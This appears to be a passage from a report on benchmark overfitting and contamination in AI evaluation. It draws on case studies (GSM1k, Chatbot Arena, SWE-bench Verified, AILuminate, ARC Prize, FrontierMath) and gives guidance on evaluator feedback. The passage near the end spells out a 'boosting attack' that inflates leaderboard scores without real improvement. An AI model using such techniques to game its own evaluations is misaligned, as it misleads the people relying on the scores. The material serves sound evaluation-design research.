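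The third explanation is that developers react mainly to scores that clearly beat their previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that reports only such scores, and they suggested that researchers already treat results roughly this way. Developers would then use much less information from the test. Suppose someone submits 1,000 models to a 1,000-item test and 20 of them set records. The exact scores of all the models could contain up to about 10,000 bits of information, but the timing and scores of the 20 records contain at most about 340.

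Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions under their rule, which withholds small changes in score, and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle. This suggests that reporting those changes had made little difference to the final order, but it doesn't show that the competitors had ignored them. Recht and colleagues found little in their own data to favour the explanation that developers ignore small changes over the explanation that they only try a limited range of models.

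### A fresh copy of a maths test

A language model's training data may contain the test, a risk that the older image classifiers mostly avoided. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of this with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems modelled on the GSM8K arithmetic test. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the new answer differed from the intended one.

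The researchers did more than most to show that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K appeared, also did about equally well on both tests.

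The models with the largest gaps scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every model size. This is more convincing than a gap in one model, because the standard error on 1,205 problems is about 1.3 points for a model that scores 70%. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems. The leading models of mid-2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had little or no gap.

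Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K items tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who chose their training data or model versions by GSM8K score. Overfitted models could still reason, and Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

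Zhang, Da and colleagues think the strongest models had learned to reason well enough that having seen the test made little difference. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Also, because scores can't exceed 100%, a model whose true score is 95% can't have a gap of more than 5 points, however much of the test it has memorised.

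Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can reveal that it learned particular GSM8K items, but not that it trained for this type of question and improved at little else. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on other maths problems removed most of the newer models' lead on GSM8K. Such training should raise scores on GSM1k as well, because its problems are of the same kind, so the gap between the two scores could stay small.

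### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site uses these contests to calculate ratings that adjust for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million contests and 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

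If 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their ratings were independent, the top scorer's rating would on average be about two standard errors above its true value. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine. Statisticians can correct for this selection if they know how many variants competed, but readers of the leaderboard did not know that number.

Companies also learn from the prompts and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the style of the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

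The paper describes the result of these advantages as overfitting to the Arena. Its training experiment supports the narrower claim that training on Arena data greatly improves performance on Arena-style prompts. Those prompts come from real users, so some of the improvement may also help people who never visit the site.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals, and they wrote to the operators in November 2024. In December the operators published a policy in which they promised to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that large differences continued. The researchers want the site to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

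Unlike a fixed test, the Arena keeps getting new prompts from visitors, so a variant that scored well by luck in private testing should lose that advantage as votes arrive after its release. This protection works only if the released model is the one on the leaderboard, which Singh and colleagues say the site did not guarantee.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a bug report or change request in an open-source software project. The model edits the code, and the evaluator runs the project's own tests on the result. OpenAI released a human-checked selection of these problems, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In February 2026 it announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave three reasons. Some tests required details that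 the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a helper function. Others checked for behaviour that the problem hadn't asked for. The problems were also public, so a high score might reflect what a model had already seen.

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every reasonable solution, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%.

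Faulty tests can favour models that have memorised the project's original fix. If a test requires a helper function's exact name, a model that remembers the fix can supply it, while one that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail. Near the top of the scale, further gains may therefore come more from memory than from skill. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, but we can't tell from this alone how many points the exposure added.

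OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Ganhotra reports that top scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI found that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed all the sound ones. We can't tell from the score whether it passed them because some tests were too lenient or because it remembered the answers.

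Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination would cause such gaps, but common programming problems are also both easier and more likely to appear online, which would have the same effect.

Akhtar and colleagues, whose saturation index appeared earlier, reportedly found that scores bunch near the top of private benchmarks about as fast as they do on public ones. This is mild evidence that contamination doesn't cause most saturation, because if it did, public benchmarks should saturate sooner. The finding doesn't distinguish genuine progress from adaptive overfitting, since either can raise scores on a private test.

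### When rankings survive and when they don't

Moritz Hardt worked on the Kaggle study, the Ladder and the papers on similar models and multiple labels. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and the article says he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Part of the answer in this line of research is that a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. If overfitting adds about the same amount to each score, the differences between models barely change. The ranking of ImageNet models held when their scores fell by more than 10 points, and Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting had not invalidated the order of the top Kaggle submissions.

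The argument depends on developers having similar access to the test and preparing for it in similar ways. Suppose one developer gets item-by-item results and raises its model's score from 70% to 94% by memorising answers, as in the earlier example. A rival model with a true score of 80% gets no feedback and still scores 80%, so the worse model leads by 14 points. GSM1k provides a milder, real example, in which an overfitted model can tie with another on GSM8K but score several points lower on new problems. Giving every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would even out the preparation, but outsiders usually can't train commercial models.

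Rankings of nearly equal models are also unreliable. A reanalysis of the Higgs contest found that the second and third teams could easily have changed places by chance. Many decisions depend on the score itself. A model's rank is of little use to a regulator that requires a score of 90%, or to a hospital that wants to know how often the model gives dangerous advice.

### Single scores and item-by-item reports

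The reassuring studies and the worrying ones mostly measured different things. Kaggle showed its competitors one number per submission, and Fregonara and colleagues used one number to choose each version. All three explanations for the lack of overfitting depend on a single number giving developers little information, so item-by-item results remove much of that protection.

On ImageNet, the best model in the 2019 study ranked the right label first for about 83% of the original pictures and in its top five for about 96%. With item-by-item results, a developer could submit the model's first guesses, keep the correct ones, and try the next guess on the rest each time, reaching about 96% on the fifth submission. This would gain about 13 points from four sets of results, while the best attack that used only scores gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores. The developer would have to match each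 result to its picture, which the original test allows.

Similarity between models also stops limiting overfitting when developers train on the items their model failed. Two models that agree on 85% of items can differ by 15 points if every disagreement favours the same one. Chance rarely produces such a pattern, but training on failed items does, because it changes answers on those items from wrong to right.

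Kaggle's competitors also had less incentive to overfit than a company that advertises its score on a reused test. The private part of Kaggle's test decided who won, so overfitting to the public part could only hurt them. The company benefits from a higher score even if its model hasn't improved, at least until customers notice.

None of the studies described here compared developers who received item-by-item results over several rounds with similar developers who received only a score. The existing measurements cover the two extremes. Honest selection by score added about a point or less in the 2026 experiment, while training on the items raised models' scores to nearly 100%. A commercial developer would fall somewhere between them, depending on what it does with the report. An evaluator could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning development teams to one kind of feedback or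 the other and then scoring all of them on reserved items.

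## Deciding what to tell the developer

Until someone runs such an experiment, evaluators have to choose their feedback without knowing how much overfitting it will cause. Feedback needs to be specific enough for the developer to act on but general enough to keep the test usable. If the evaluator reports only that a model scored 90% on questions about medicine doses, the developer has almost nothing to work on. Sending the failed questions with their answers gives the developer much more to work on, but also makes it easy to reach 100% by fitting the model to those questions.

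Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and oversight bodies can see more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models. Where a dataset is too dangerous to release, the department suggests that evaluators explain how they built and validated it, and possibly add synthetic examples. It also warns that developers can use released items to generate training data, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test to reduce contamination substantially.

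*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. It recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination, and inspecting items by hand where possible. The Canadian advice does not specify what "detailed findings" should contain when the developer will take the same test again, and it describes no report that the department has sent to a developer.

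### How to write general-case feedback

To report failures without revealing any item, an evaluator first groups them by suspected cause. Grouping by subject is easier but less useful, because a model can fail two questions about the same drug for unrelated reasons, and the developer needs to know which cause to work on.

The evaluator then has to go back to the items that the model passed. Five failures on unit conversion mean a lot if the test has 12 such items and very little if it has 90. Labeling every item before seeing any results helps, because anyone who searches ten failures for something in common will probably find it.

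The failure rate for each group needs an interval. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends intervals for almost all evaluations, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Groups within a test are much smaller than that, and the simple standard error becomes unreliable for them. The Wilson interval, which reproduces the Canadian figures, is a better choice:

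( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items in the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Small groups can also reveal results on individual items. If only one item has a certain feature, the rate for that group is the item's result. Overlapping groups can reveal them too. Suppose the evaluator reports 5 failures among 12 conversion questions, and 4 among the 11 that don't mention syrup. The developer can subtract and learn that the model failed the syrup question. An evaluator can prevent most of this by reporting no group smaller than, for example, ten items, and by keeping the same groups from one round to the next.

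The next kind of feedback describes what the model does wrong and includes newly written examples. These should differ from the live items (those that still count towards the score) in situation, numbers and answer, not only in wording, because Opoku and Banahene found that most of what a model gains by training on an item carries over to other wordings. The evaluator should also run the examples on the model before sending them, because if the model passes them all, the suspected cause is probably wrong.

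The last step is to check whether anyone could reconstruct a live item from the report. The evaluator can give the draft to a language model, or to a colleague who has never seen the test, and ask for several hundred questions that fit the description. The evaluator then compares these with the live items by meaning as well as wording, since a search for shared words missed the reworded copies that Yang and colleagues made. Because some close matches will occur by chance in any narrow subject, the evaluator can repeat the exercise with only the benchmark's public description. If the draft produces clearly more close matches, it is too specific. The comparison should run on the evaluator's own computers, because sending live items to an outside company's model would expose them.

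### Ten failed prompts and the report they produce

Suppose a test includes 100 questions about medicine doses, and the model fails these ten.

| No. | Failed question, shortened | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many millilitres of a 120 mg per 5 ml syrup give a 20 kg child 15 mg per kg? | 300 (correct: 12.5) |
| 2 | How many 25-microgram tablets make 0.075 mg? | 30 (correct: 3) |
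| 3 | What is 50 micrograms a minute in milligrams an hour? | 3,000 (correct: 3) |
| 4 | How many milligrams is 2 mg per kg for a patient who weighs 154 pounds? | 308 (correct: 140) |
| 5 | How many 62.5-microgram tablets make 0.125 mg? | 20 (correct: 2) |
| 6 | What dose of drug A suits a patient whose notes end by mentioning kidney failure? | The usual dose |
| 7 | What dose of drug B suits a patient on dialysis? | The usual dose |
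| 8 | What dose of drug C suits a patient whose blood test shows weak kidneys? | The usual dose |
| 9 | What is the maximum daily dose of drug D? | A wrong figure |
| 10 | How often should a patient take drug E? | "Every 12 hours" (the grader accepts only "twice a day") |

The tenth answer is right, so the evaluator corrects the grading rule and raises the score to 91%. Of the 100 questions, 12 require a conversion between units, 20 concern patients with weak kidneys, and 68 do neither. The model therefore failed 5 of 12, 3 of 20 and 1 of 68. The evaluator sends this report:

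> The model failed 42% of questions that require converting between units (95% interval: 19% to 68%). It either left out the conversion or was wrong by a factor of ten. A new example of this type asks how many millilitres a patient must drink every 15 minutes to finish 1.5 litres of a solution evenly over three hours. The model also failed 15% of questions about patients with weak kidneys (5% to 36%), each time by recommending the usual dose. There were few of these failures, so this result may be partly due to chance. In a new example of this type, a nurse asks how far apart to space a drug's doses for a patient with a quarter of normal kidney function. The model failed about 1% of the other questions (0% to 8%).

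The report omits question 9 because a missing fact about one drug isn't a pattern, and naming the drug would nearly disclose the item. The three failure counts contain at most about 14 bits of information, compared with 100 bits for an item-by-item report. If the developer fixes only the conversions, the score should rise by up to five points on these items and by a similar amount on new ones.

The evaluator may still have misjudged the cause. The model could have failed questions 6 to 8 because it overlooked the patient's kidneys or because it didn't know how to adjust the dose, and each cause would need a different fix. Writing such a report for 300 failures would also take far more work than sending a list. A developer can still prepare for the test's mix of questions. If conversions make up 12% of the test but 2% of what pharmacists ask, a developer who concentrates on them will improve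 the model's test score more than its usefulness to pharmacists.

### AILuminate's practice and official tests

An evaluator can avoid much of this work by giving developers a separate practice set and letting them find their own failures. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, does this with its AILuminate safety test. The test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and grades it by the share of its responses that break the rules for each category. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grading (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

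Developers can use these prompts in four ways, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out together with the rules on publication.

| Test | Prompts | Grader | What the developer can see | Publishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open to anyone | Open-source | Each prompt and its result | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open-source | Each prompt and its result | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | Each prompt and its result | No |
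| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Grades only | Yes |

MLCommons tells developers that they cannot review the official prompts their model failed, so they may find it hard to contest a grade. The official report gives one of five grades overall and for each hazard. If it contains nothing else, it can carry at most about 30 bits, compared with 12,000 for a list of results for each prompt. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, developers may advertise only official results that MLCommons has already published. They may discuss practice results internally if they label them as unofficial. This removes one reason to overfit to the practice set, because developers cannot advertise a high practice score.

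MLCommons also asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, since that would make the practice score a poor guide to the official one. They may look at failures, judge what went wrong and change the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe another rule, which forbids methods that raise the score without making the model correspondingly safer, such as studying the hazard topics and tuning the model to refuse questions about them. A developer who breaks the rules can face a permanent ban. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a service that will offer practice runs to guide tuning and official runs to verify the result.

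### Does the practice test contain half of the official one?

On its page for technical users, MLCommons describes the online practice test as a random subset of "approximately 50%" of the "full benchmark prompt set". A reader could take this to mean that developers see half of the official prompts during practice. If they did, a model with 0.9 times as many violations as the reference system, which is graded Good, could reach Very Good without any improvement on the unseen half. Its developer would only have to patch every failure in the half it had seen, which would lower the ratio to about 0.45.

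The numbers support a harmless reading. The practice and official sets have 12,000 prompts each, so the practice set is half of the 24,000 total. According to MLCommons' FAQ, no prompt belongs to both sets. The proportion still seems to hold. An MLCommons overview displayed in January 2026 gives 12,000 prompts of each kind per language, and in April MLCommons (2026) again gave a total of 24,000 for version 1.0. These figures leave out the reserve prompts that MLCommons keeps for rotation into the official test, so the practice set is slightly less than half of all the prompts it has written.

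The same page also describes the demo as a 10% sample of the official test, which would make a tenth of the confidential prompts public. This is probably a mistake too, because Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons' FAQ and its announcement of the demo all describe the demo as 10% of the practice set. Both sets have 12,000 prompts, so the demo's size of 1,200 fits either description. MLCommons should correct the page, because outsiders can't see the confidential prompts and have to rely on such descriptions.

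### What a practice set can still give away

Because the split is random, comparing scores on the two sets can reveal overfitting to the practice set. Without overfitting, a model that breaks the rules on 1% of prompts should score nearly the same on both, and a difference of about 0.25 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the difference would have to be almost 0.9 points, so the check is much weaker.

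But the split can also hide overfitting. Ghosh and colleagues say that suppliers could write several variants of one prompt, as long as they weren't essentially the same. If MLCommons split the pool prompt by prompt, some variants of the same original probably ended up in both the practice set and the official set. Training on the practice set would then raise the official score too, much as Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a reasoning benchmark raised scores on the other half. An evaluator who builds a practice set should keep all variants of an original in the same set.

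Feedback can also reveal how the grader judges responses. MLCommons keeps the grader's design secret so that developers can't use a copy to filter out every model response it would mark as unsafe. Yet the online practice test shows the grader's verdict on each response, and a developer who collected 12,000 verdicts per run could train a model to imitate it. The private grader is still worth offering for practice, because a developer who uses a different one may spend weeks fixing responses that the official grader would have accepted.

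MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework that checks benchmarks for 57 ways they can fail, and that the median among 26 benchmarks was 5. AILuminate's score probably reflects the precautions in its design more than any measurement of overfitting.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, puzzles and simple games whose rules the test-taker has to work out. It gives developers less help than MLCommons does. In its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation tells companies that its evaluations are "Not a Development Tool" and that they shouldn't expect continuous rounds of improvement based on its feedback.

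The foundation divides its tasks into three sets by how far it trusts the people who handle them. Anyone can download the public tasks and use them for research and development. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test leading commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so the developers receive the tasks and must agree not to retain the data. The foundation acknowledges that some of these tasks may still leak over time. It reserves the private set for its competition, where entrants submit self-contained programs and the tasks need not leave the foundation's control. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports the best scores only on the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination.

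An AILuminate developer can practise on thousands of prompts with the official grader, while an ARC developer has to work from the public tasks. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because a puzzle answer is right or wrong and needs no secret grader. The greater difference is in how comparable the sets are. MLCommons drew its two sets at random from one pool, so scores on them should match. The foundation's sets sometimes differ in difficulty, and it accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results lie within a stated range of each other:

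- 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier
- 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where difficulty is closely matched
- 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder

For ARC-AGI-3, the rule can miss overfitting to the public tasks. Suppose a system that hasn't overfitted to either set scores 50% on the public tasks and 60% on the semi-private ones. If its developer then gets it to memorise enough public tasks to score 60% on those too, the two scores match. The foundation also watches for a narrowing gap between the sets as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, but here the gap would narrow because the system had memorised public tasks.

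### The case for showing the items

All these arrangements depend on the items being sound, and few outsiders can check a secret item. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need every item, with each model's response and score, to find out whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. They give two kinds of evidence that a total score doesn't show.

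Some test items are faulty. To find them, Jiang and colleagues calculated, for each item, the correlation across many models between passing that item and scoring well on the rest of the test. A good item has a clearly positive correlation. Among 567 MMLU items, with results from 66 models, one item reached 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, and a negative correlation means that models that did well on the rest of the test tended to fail the item. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question could cause this. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor that experts had reviewed, had far fewer such items but still had some. The correlation only shows which items may be faulty, so someone has to read each one to see what, if anything, is wrong with it.

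The other is a test that measures the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 items meant to test simple deduction. Each item lists which animals fear which others and asks what a particular animal fears. The items fell into three clusters based on how models performed on them, and the clusters largely matched the items' correct answers. Some models apparently tended to answer "wolf" whatever the facts, and scored well when that was correct. A developer who received only the total score would not have seen this pattern and would have tried to improve its model's deduction.

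Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found a similar problem in safety tests, using the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning ability and −0.06 with safety. A developer who added safety training after a poor BBQ score might therefore be working on the wrong problem. General-case feedback can correct this mistake only if the evaluator has noticed that BBQ scores track reasoning more than safety.

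Jiang and colleagues also answer the objection that publishing items causes contamination. They argue that secrecy widens the gap between data owners and everyone else, and that open items and results would help more researchers detect contamination. To make this practical, they have built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets with over 8 million scored responses.

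Detecting contamination is a limited remedy. The cleaning methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed few reworded copies from training data, and finding contamination afterwards doesn't restore the score. Ai2 also acknowledges that someone could use its estimates to remove a benchmark's most informative safety questions, creating a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. It considers the added transparency worth that risk.

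### FrontierMath's errors

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, shows how many errors can go unnoticed in a secret test. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, keeps most of the problems unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after people had checked the problems, a new version released in June addressed errors in 42% of them. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which matches the 42% and the 338 problems that remain.

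Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, as one would expect if every model had lost credit for correct answers because of the errors. The original rankings were roughly usable, but the scores were too low, and any feedback based on those scores would have sent developers looking for weaknesses their models didn't have.

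The errors Epoch found are strong evidence that somebody has to examine the problems one at a time, because no total score could have revealed which ones were wrong. But Epoch found them without publishing the problems, so they are only weak evidence for openness. Publishing a benchmark also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI announced the extent of its faulty tests only 18 months after releasing it.

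### Releasing item data without spoiling the test

An evaluator can keep a test secret while it is in use and still provide much of what Jiang and colleagues want by publishing the items and results after retiring them. Their own analysis of MMLU used models from before November 2023, so old data was good enough to show which items were faulty. But errors then come to light only after people have relied on the scores. To catch them sooner, an evaluator can let independent reviewers inspect the live items in confidence. These reviewers would belong to the trusted group in the Canadian advice, which can see more than the public.

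Wang and Heckel's results suggest that retired items also give developers training material, so the new items need to be more than reworded versions of the old ones. If an evaluator writes new items from the old templates, publishing the retired items reveals much of the next test.

An intermediate choice is to publish a table of which models passed which items, with random item numbers and no text. Researchers could calculate the correlations and find suspicious clusters, but they couldn't explain the clusters, since Jiang and colleagues understood the deduction clusters only after looking at the answers. The table would also reveal item-by-item results, though these are hard to exploit without the questions. Publishing the table only after the test is retired would remove that risk.

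MLCommons says its methods should be open and its prompts private. It says every prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and why, and it is developing measures of how difficult each prompt is and how well it distinguishes between models. These records could help reviewers considerably, provided someone outside MLCommons can compare them with the prompts.

### When a failure is too dangerous to withhold

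Suppose a chatbot already in public use gives working instructions for a serious crime whenever someone disguises the request as homework. If a general-case report mentions only "some disguised requests", the developer has to search for the disguise while other people may already be using it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, one example of each kind of jailbreak was enough to produce a fix that worked on variants. Giving the developer a single example can therefore do far more for public safety than keeping one test item secret.

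Canadian government advice supports disclosure here. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators could securely send results that document jailbreak methods to the model's developers and trusted government institutions, while withholding them from the public. MLCommons makes no such exception in its answers to common questions. Its practice set reduces the need for one, because a developer will usually find the same kind of failure there. Rare kinds are less certain to appear. For example, a practice set of 12,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that affects one prompt in 12,000.

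The usual solution is to disclose the item, retire it and replace it. The evaluator sends the developer the prompt and the model's response through a secure channel, and stops counting the item towards the score. The evaluator should also retire close variants of the item, since the developer's fix will probably cover them.

Replacing disclosed failures with random new items makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the evaluator discloses the ten worst and replaces them with ten random new ones. Even if the developer changes nothing, the model will comply with the other 20 and, on average, 0.3 of the new ones, so its measured failure rate will drop from 3% to about 2%. The evaluator can limit this by replacing each item with a new one of the same kind, which an unrepaired model would probably also fail. For a decision that depends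 on the exact rate, an entirely new set is safer.

This exception also has to stay rare. A model that fails 1% of AILuminate's official prompts fails about 120, and disclosing them all would be a return to item-by-item feedback. The most relevant considerations seem to be how much harm a delay could cause and whether the developer could reproduce the failure from a description. If the harm is moderate, the evaluator can send the description first and the item only if the developer can't find the problem within a few days.

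### Matching the feedback to the purpose

Evaluators often want to use one test for several purposes, and the two that most often conflict are helping a developer improve a model and certifying the result. Using separate items for each purpose resolves most of this conflict. The evaluator also has to decide how often the developer may ask for feedback.

| Purpose | What to tell the developer | What to do with the items |
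|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Item-by-item results on a practice set, or a general-case report on the official test | Keep practice items out of the official score |
| Ranking | One score with its interval, in the same form for every developer | Withhold item results until the items retire |
| Certification | A grade, or pass or fail, with a general-case report if the model fails | Keep live items secret, but let independent reviewers inspect them |
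| Urgent repair | The failed item and the model's response, sent privately | Retire the item and its close variants, and replace them with new items of the same kind |

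## Limiting what repeated scores reveal

Hiding the items does not fully prevent overfitting. Even if the evaluator returns only a single score each time, a developer who collects enough of these scores can raise the next one without improving the model.

### Turning random guesses into 65%

Blum and Hardt demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with what they call a boosting attack. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. The attacker takes four steps:

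1. Fill in 500 answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Keep the sheets that scored above 50%.
4. Answer each item the way most of the kept sheets answer it, and submit the result.

A random sheet gets 500 of the 1,000 items right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. About half of the sheets score above 50%, and those average about 513 right, or 51.3%. They scored higher only by chance, but they did so on these particular items, so a sheet kept for scoring above 50% has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any one of them.

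The vote adds up these small advantages. Of 250 kept sheets, about 128 should have the right answer to a given item, which is 3 more than half. The count varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 8, so the right answer wins the vote unless the count falls about 0.4 standard deviations below its average. That gives an expected score of about 65%. For k random sheets and n items, the general formula is approximately

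Φ( √(k / πn) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. On fresh items the vote scores 50%, because it contains nothing but guesses, so the score gap is about 15 points. Picking the best of the 500 sheets without a vote would give only about 55%. An attacker who also reversed every answer on the losing sheets and counted them in the vote would reach about 71%.

A developer can carry out this attack without reading the questions. Each submitted program uses a different arbitrary but fixed rule to convert the text of any question into a yes or no. The final program applies all the kept rules to each question and gives the majority answer. It would score about 65% on the evaluator's secret items, although the rules ignore what the questions mean.

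Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final vote scored far too high on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

### The best of 27 honest versions

Many developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions, as many as Meta tested privately in Chatbot Arena, on 500 items, and every version has a true score of 70%. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score should be about 74%, two standard errors above the true score.

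The gain shrinks when the versions fail the same items. For 27 equally good versions it is approximately

2.0 × √(d / 2n)

where d is the share of items on which one version is right and another is wrong. Independent errors at 70% give d = 0.42 and a gain of 4.1 points. If two versions differ on 15% of items, as pairs of ImageNet models did on average in the study by Mania and colleagues, the gain falls to about 2.4 points. At 5% it is 1.4 points.

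Testing more versions adds little. With 270 independent versions, the gain would be about 6 points instead of 4. Each extra submission raises the score much more in the boosting attack because the attack combines the results instead of picking one.

### How many items a reused test needs

The error bounds from earlier show the same contrast. The error is about √(log k / n) for k models chosen in advance, and up to about √(k / n) for models chosen adaptively. Hardt and Recht prove that the boosting attack produces an error of about √(k / n). They also prove an upper limit of order √(k log(n + 1) / n), so no attack on a score-only leaderboard can produce a much larger error.

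An evaluator can solve these formulas for the number of items a test needs. The table does this for a maximum error of 3 points, leaving out constants. Two of its rows describe remedies. One adds random noise to each score, which improves the bound to roughly k^(1/4) / √n, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The other is the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

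| How the developer chooses models | What the evaluator reports | Items for 100 models | Items for 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | Exact scores | 5,100 | 10,200 |
| Adaptively | Exact scores | 111,000 | 11.1 million |
| Adaptively | Noisy scores | 11,000 | 111,000 |
| Adaptively | Clear records only | 171,000 | 341,000 |

Because the figures leave out constants, the growth from left to right is more informative than comparing the rows. Testing a hundred times as many adaptive models requires a hundred times as many items when exact scores are reported, but only twice as many when only clear records are. However, even the starting figure for clear records is more items than nearly any evaluator could supply.

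Measured overfitting is far smaller than these bounds allow, so the bounds are more useful for comparing reporting rules than for predicting how much overfitting has inflated a particular score.

### Submission limits and rounding

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer tests. With ten random sheets instead of 500, the boosting attack gains only about 2 points on a 1,000-item test. But the limit has to apply to the total number of submissions, because a developer allowed five a day can make 500 in a hundred days.

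Repeated testing may lead to overfitting even when the tasks are kept private. Competitors never saw ARC-AGI's private tasks, but they ran about 10,000 evaluations on them over four years of contests. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, report that the benchmark's creators suspect it is now overfitted as a result.

A strict limit on submissions also leaves honest developers with less information. A developer with ten ideas and three submissions has to choose among the ideas some other way, which is much easier with a practice set like the one MLCommons provides. The evaluator also has to count submissions by company rather than by account, because otherwise a developer with several accounts would get several times the limit.

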